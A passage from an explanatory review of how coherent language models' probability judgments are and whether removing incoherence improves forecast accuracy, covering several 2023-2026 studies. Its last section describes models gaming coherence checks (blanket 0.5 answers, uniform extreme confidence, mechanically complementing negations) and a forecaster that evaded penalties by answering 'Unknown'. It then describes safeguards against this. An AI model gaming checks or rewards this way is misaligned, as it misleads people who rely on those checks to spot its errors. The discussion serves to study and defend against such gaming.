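Comparisons of methods for measuring confidence suggest the same thing. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on nine models and four sets of factual questions. They measured robustness by keeping the question and answer fixed, wording the instructions in ten different ways, and recording how much the confidence varied. A score of 1 means that the confidence did not vary.

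Xia and colleagues found that robustness and their other measures of consistency were largely independent of calibration. By contrast, calibration error and the Brier score ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On the PopQA dataset, for example, robustness and calibration diverged in results averaged over models.

| Method | Robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Number written by the model | 0.98 | 0.61 |
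| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Of the two most robust methods in this table, one has the best calibration and the other has the worst. A robust method gives stable numbers, but they may still be wrong.

This test was mild, however. The wording of the instructions changed, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", but the question itself stayed the same. Most methods had robustness scores above 0.9, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Negating a question or splitting an event into parts might produce larger inconsistencies that are more closely related to calibration.

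*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also found no consistent relationship between wording and quality. When the researchers used an equivalent prompt to ask for confidence in the same answers, the reported confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4.0% and 9.1% of them. A paraphrase improved DeepSeek's ranking score from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. The change in confidence shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but not which wording is better.

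*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found a closer link. It trained guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. Their calibration error fell by up to 40%, although the training did not aim at calibration. This is some evidence that inconsistency and miscalibration can share a cause. But the training also made the models more accurate, which may itself have improved their calibration.

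The researchers also tested the reverse by adjusting the models' confidence to improve calibration and then measuring consistency, which improved by varying amounts. They used temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme without changing which side of 0.5 they fall on. Pulling overconfident scores towards 0.5 can shrink the differences between paraphrases without improving the model's understanding of the text, so part of the improvement may come from hedging.

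### Coherent updates from wrong assumptions

Coherence can even make answers worse if a model's other probabilities are wrong. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a study published by Apple, examined how models change their probabilities when they receive new evidence. For a coherent model, the new probability must follow from its earlier ones by Bayes' theorem. In odds form, this is

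new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false).

Chen and colleagues tested several ways for a model to update its probabilities in light of evidence. Some produced updates that followed Bayes' theorem almost exactly, while in others the model used a rule of thumb it had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on tasks that depended on the updated probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that the exact updates relied on the models' assumptions about the world, which were wrong.

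An incoherent probability judgment can be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having an infection and estimates that a positive test is nine times as likely with the infection as without it, when it is only twice as likely. After a positive test, Bayes' theorem applied to the model's estimates gives a 90% chance of infection, but the correct figure is 67%. If the model answers 70%, its judgments are incoherent, but its answer is much closer to the truth than 90%.

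Removing incoherence by adjusting all the related answers together can guarantee a better total score. An exact Bayesian update, however, changes only the final answer to match the model's prior and its assumption about the test, so an error in either one carries over in full.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found the opposite, that poor updating markedly reduced performance. It tested models on the guessing game Twenty Questions and on an artificial task about proteins. In the simplest version of the protein task, a formula gives the exact probability a model should reach. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models neither followed the formula reliably nor stayed consistent with their own earlier probabilities.

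The two findings are compatible if the tasks differ in how reliable the assumptions are. When a task supplies the correct rules, as the simple protein task does, any departure from Bayes' theorem is an error. But a model that has to make its own assumptions about the world may get some wrong, and a departure from the theorem may then offset the mistake.

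## What happens to accuracy when incoherence is removed

Correlations do not show whether incoherence helps cause a model's errors or merely accompanies them. Removing the incoherence tests this more directly. If contradictions occur where a model is wrong, a method that removes them should make its answers more accurate.

Comparing accuracy before and after incoherence is removed shows the effect of coherence only if nothing else changes. A method that also averages several runs, uses more evidence or learns from outcomes may improve accuracy for those reasons, so it has to be compared with a version that does the same things without aiming at coherence.

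### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

Projection replaces a model's answers with the nearest coherent set, usually the one that requires the smallest total squared change. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. A win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so these answers are incoherent, and projection moves both to 0.45. If the correct probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both answers improve. If the correct probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was already right and projection makes it worse.

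The dominance theorem guarantees a lower total squared error over all the questions, but the error on the one question a user cares about may not fall.

Projection doesn't guarantee that more answers will fall on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.60 in one wording and 0.30 in another. Projection moves both to 0.45, which reduces the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605. But it also moves the first answer below 0.5, so both are now on the wrong side.

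Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found mixed results with a small Qwen model and 206 pairs of answers. Projection raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs that worded the same statement in two ways. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that making the answers agree across wordings improved accuracy.

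### Correcting a forecaster by betting against it

In the logarithmic market described earlier, a trader who exploits incoherent answers stops trading when the prices are coherent. Paleka and colleagues used these final prices as improved forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates a related one such as its negation, and asks an ordinary model both questions. It then returns the trader's final price for the original question. For a complement pair with answers p and q, this averages the log-odds of p and 1 − q, the two forecasts of the same event.

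The corrected forecasts can still be incoherent, because each question is paired with a different one. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Pairing the original question with the first paraphrase changes its forecast to about 0.55. Pairing the first paraphrase with the second changes its forecast to about 0.65, so the gap between the original question and its paraphrase is still about 0.10. Applying the procedure again to the corrected answers can narrow the gap, but each level doubles the number of answers needed for a pair, so four levels need 16.

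Paleka and colleagues tested up to four levels of correction with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The forecaster became more consistent on whichever check they used for the correction, and each added level increased the gain. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the law of total probability. When they corrected for negation and paraphrases together, consistency improved on both.

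However, neither accuracy nor consistency on the other checks improved reliably, even though consistency had correlated with accuracy across different forecasters. The experiment was preliminary, with one weak model and only a few versions of the method because of the cost, so it can't rule out a small benefit. It does show that a model's score on a coherence check can improve with little or no effect on its errors.

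### Reconciling forecasts through their reasoning

A language model can explain its forecasts, unlike a market, which gives a trader only prices. The explanations may show which of two conflicting probabilities deserves more trust. Yuan and colleagues built a method around this idea and tested it on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions drawn from prediction markets and from regularly updated datasets such as economic statistics and share prices.

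The method has three stages:

- Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question: its negation, alternatives that complete a partition, and a chain of broader and narrower events. The original and its relatives form a cluster, with 7.2 questions on average.
- GPT-5.1 forecasts every question separately. It can search the web, but only for pages published before the question's release date, and the researchers blocked prediction-market sites. It returns a probability and a short explanation.
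- A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and explanations in the cluster and gives a new probability for each question.

Another model checked the logical relations in the clusters. The researchers then reviewed 150 groups that it had approved and found no mistakes.

The Qwen model's training gave roughly equal weight to three goals: achieving a low Brier score on the original questions, avoiding violations of the logical relations, and staying close to GPT-5.1's forecasts. The training questions had all resolved before March 2026. The test used 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between May and July 2026, and the two groups counted equally.

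| Measure | GPT-5.1's forecasts | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Squared error in the sums of complement pairs | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Squared error in the sums of larger partitions | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |
| Amount by which nested events are out of order | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |

The Brier score improved by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. These figures are averages over three training runs, and all four improvements are statistically significant.

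Here coherence and accuracy improved together, as we would expect if incoherence is a sign of error. But the method also used several forecasts, their explanations and past outcomes, so the gain in accuracy may not come from coherence alone. Yuan and colleagues compared the method with simpler ways of changing the same forecasts. In the next table, "sums" combines complement pairs and larger partitions, and a negative number is an improvement.

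| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Pulling forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −2.8% | −23.7% |
| Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 | +1.7% | +27.8% | +5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

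Two of these methods removed every violation. Projection improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while GPT-5.1 made it 4.0% worse. GPT-5.1 received the questions, the original probabilities and a list of the logical rules, but no explanations. It gave all the new probabilities in one reply, where a model can easily make them add up. The forecasts became less accurate even though GPT-5.1 had instructions to use its judgment about the events instead of just forcing the numbers to fit.

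Projection's gain is modest for a related reason. GPT-5.1 forecast the negated questions less accurately than the originals, with a Brier score of 0.176 instead of 0.152. Based on these scores and the size of the violations, averaging each original forecast with one minus the forecast for its negation would give both questions a score of about 0.152. All of the guaranteed improvement would therefore be on the negated questions, not on the originals that people wanted answered. The 2.8% gain probably comes from the partitions and nested events, which the full projection also uses.

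### Where the useful information was

To find out which part of their method mattered, Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
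| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained Qwen model | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |
| No explanations | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |

Without the explanations, most of the accuracy gain disappeared, although the answers were almost as coherent as before. The remaining gain of 2.7% is about what projection achieves without training. So the probabilities and their contradictions seem to contribute a gain of about 3%, and the explanations account for most of the rest.

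The penalty for incoherence did not measurably improve accuracy. Without it, the sums had more than three times as much incoherence, but the model's Brier score was slightly better, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Using related questions also added little accuracy. A model given ten explanations of the *same* question did almost as well as one given explanations of seven related questions, and that difference could also easily be due to chance.

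The two tests of GPT-5.1 as a reconciler show the same separation. With the explanations but no list of rules, it improved accuracy by 5.8% and left the order of nested events almost as inconsistent as before. With the rules but no explanations, it achieved perfect coherence and lost accuracy. (The format may account for part of the difference in coherence, because it answered one question at a time in the first test and all of them together in the second.)

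An explanation helps because each forecast comes from its own web search and may rest on different evidence. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the forecast for a narrow win might focus on party nominations and the one for a clear win on the economy and polls, much as the earlier forecaster used a barometer for rain and a satellite picture for dry weather. A reader can tell from the two numbers that at least one forecast is missing something, and can use the explanations to find out what it is.

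Averaging ten runs improved accuracy by 6.6% without any logical relations or training, and the full method's advantage over it was not statistically significant. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the random variance. That makes it possible to estimate how much of each problem was random:

- Averaging cut the squared error in complement sums by 76%, so random variation caused about 85% of it.
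- It cut the squared error in partition sums by only 21%, so random variation caused about a quarter of it.
- It cut the Brier score by 6.6%, so random variation caused about 7.3% of the score. Averaging more runs could not improve accuracy by more than that.

Random variation therefore produced most of the contradictions between complements and some of the error. Removing it reduces both, so incoherence and error can be linked without either causing the other. The larger contradictions in partitions were mostly stable. Removing them by projection improved accuracy by 2.8%, so most of the forecasts' remaining error did not show up as incoherence.

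The study covers one forecaster and three kinds of logical relation, and the researchers supplied the relations. A forecaster that varied less between runs would gain less from averaging, and one that explained itself poorly would probably gain less from having its explanations read.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could also try to make the model itself coherent. Betz and Richardson made an early attempt in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They trained small T5 models on artificial texts and then on texts the models had written themselves. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first but gradually became coherent. The extra training also seemed to help them update related beliefs when given new evidence.

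*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* explains, in a similar artificial setting, why such models start out inconsistent. They tend to believe each sentence to the extent that the training texts assert it. Suppose one author accepts both A and B, another only A, and a third only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A model that adopts the majority view on each sentence therefore accepts A and B separately but rejects their combination, even though each author is consistent. Training the models on texts they had written themselves reduced such conflicts. Their beliefs also became more informative, so they had not become more coherent by giving up beliefs. Both studies used artificial worlds and models far weaker than current ones, so they are mainly of historical interest.

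*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes a more general proposal based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if some well-defined belief or goal could account for it. De Finetti's theorem about Dutch books is an example. Andrews suggests generating events with known logical relations, asking the model for their probabilities, and penalising the model in training by the arbitrage profit its answers allow. This needs no outcomes or human ratings, and it covers every coherence requirement on those answers at once.

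Andrews reports no training experiments and warns against using coherence as the only goal, because a coherent model's beliefs could still be terrible. Under the proposal, a model that plays a weather forecaster in one conversation and another role in the next can give different probabilities in each without being incoherent, so each set of questions should fix one role.

### An experiment with a betting penalty

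Dragonevskiy ran training experiments with such a penalty, and offers a reason why ordinary training on text may not be enough. Suppose half the writers of a model's training texts assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write informally just as often. A perfect text predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bettor can buy a bet on the claim with a $1 payout for 20 cents, sell it back for 80 cents and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

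More data or a larger model wouldn't change this, because both answers are correct predictions of the text. The style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of how to phrase a question gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. Training on text never compares the answers to the two phrasings, so Dragonevskiy added a term that does.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One version was trained only to answer factual questions. Training for a second version added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its answers, either by betting on a statement and its negation or by betting on the same statement in two formats. A later version added a Brier score on the betting-test statements known to be true or false. The table gives averages over four runs of each trained version. "Chains" are questions that require combining several comparisons,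 such as who is oldest.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Facts answered correctly | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Chains answered correctly | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% | 95.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated incoherence between statements and their negations, but on average the model answered fewer questions correctly than after training on facts alone. One almost perfectly coherent run answered 85.5% of the facts and 97.5% of the chains correctly, while two others did no better than chance on the chains. Dragonevskiy found that runs collapsed in two ways. The model either gave every statement a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each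 other but had little relation to the truth.

Adding the Brier score prevented most of this, though the later version also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which may have helped. In a larger comparison, with a weaker penalty and ten runs, the model answered 84.8% of the facts correctly, compared with 83.2% after training on facts alone. That difference is too small to show that coherence improved accuracy. The safer conclusion is that a model can become much more coherent with little loss of accuracy, as long as something else in its training rewards accuracy.

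To separate the effects of the two added terms, Dragonevskiy also trained a version with the Brier score but no penalty. The median profit from negations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, but the profit across formats did not fall. Learning the correct answers for both a statement and its negation removes some of the conflict between them, but it apparently does not teach a model to give the same answer in every format.

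Accuracy was also sensitive to the balance between the penalty and the Brier score. With the same settings, one of four runs of the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on the facts. This did not happen in four further runs that used either a smaller penalty or more weight on the Brier score.

### Training on outcomes alone

If incoherence is a symptom of inaccuracy, a model that learns to forecast better should become more coherent even without a penalty for incoherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* offers a test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit, and on 2,000 yes/no questions. They rewarded correct answers and good probabilities, but not coherence. The trained model forecast more accurately and was better calibrated.

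Its coherence improved much less evenly. On the questions about events up to 2028, the average profit in the logarithmic market fell by 15%.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" lies within its logical limits | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event is no likelier than its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrases get equal answers | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
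| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| An event and its negation sum to one | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The overall improvement was only 4% by the other measure, which compares violations with random error. The paper's main text gives larger improvements of 44% and 19%, but these figures do not match its detailed results.

Accuracy and most kinds of coherence thus improved together, but results on the complement check, the simplest and most widely used one, got worse. This may be partly because nearly all the training questions had the model name its own best guess and give a probability for it, so it got little practice at judging negations. A developer who tested only complement pairs would have concluded that the training had made the forecaster worse.

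### Passing the checks without knowing more

A model trained to be coherent can improve its coherence score without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues call this a risk of Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The simplest way for a model to appear coherent without knowing the answers is to answer 0.5 to everything, which passes seven of the ten checks. Extreme answers can also appear coherent. Before coherence training, Qwen2.5-7B had a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001 on Dragonevskiy's main test, and most of its answers were close to 0 or 1, even though some of the statements were about invented people and objects that it could not know anything about. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was confident about real things and much less so about invented ones. Including questions that nobody could answer is therefore an easy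 way to distinguish knowledge from indiscriminate confidence.

A model could also learn to answer a negated question by subtracting its probability for the original event from one. The two probabilities would then sum to one and pass the check, even if both were wrong. This would hurt anyone who uses contradictions to spot errors, because the model would be as consistent on the questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right.

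Rewards based on outcomes can be gamed too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model rewarded only with a version of the Brier score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence, which safely avoided a penalty on hard questions. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

Paleka and colleagues propose two safeguards. One is to pick checks at random for each question during training, so that the model can't learn to pass only one kind. The other is to have a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. Andrews also suggests using a second model in this way, and describing each problem in several ways so that differences in the model's answers between wordings count as violations.

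Dragonevskiy tried a simple opponent of this kind. A small network divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four of these could never guarantee a profit because their statements were not really related. Without labels marking the other four as genuine, the network increased their share of its stake from about 50% to 75%. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against a perfect bettor, and kept its accuracy on facts. But on chains it answered only 73.5% correctly, so the safeguard may have made training less stable. The opponent also chose from a prepared list, which is much easier than inventing revealing questions.

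Testing a trained model on wordings it has never seen can help show whether it learned only a surface trick. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, with one Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" and tested it with another. The median profit rose from almost zero with the old phrase to 0.005 with the new one, compared with 0.126 for the version trained without the penalty. Most of what the model had learned therefore carried over to the new phrase.

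Random checks, opponents and new wordings make it harder for a model to pass by hedging or memorizing a pattern. They can't catch a model whose answers all follow from one mistaken distribution. To catch that, developers need held-out questions with known answers, including negated and reworded ones.
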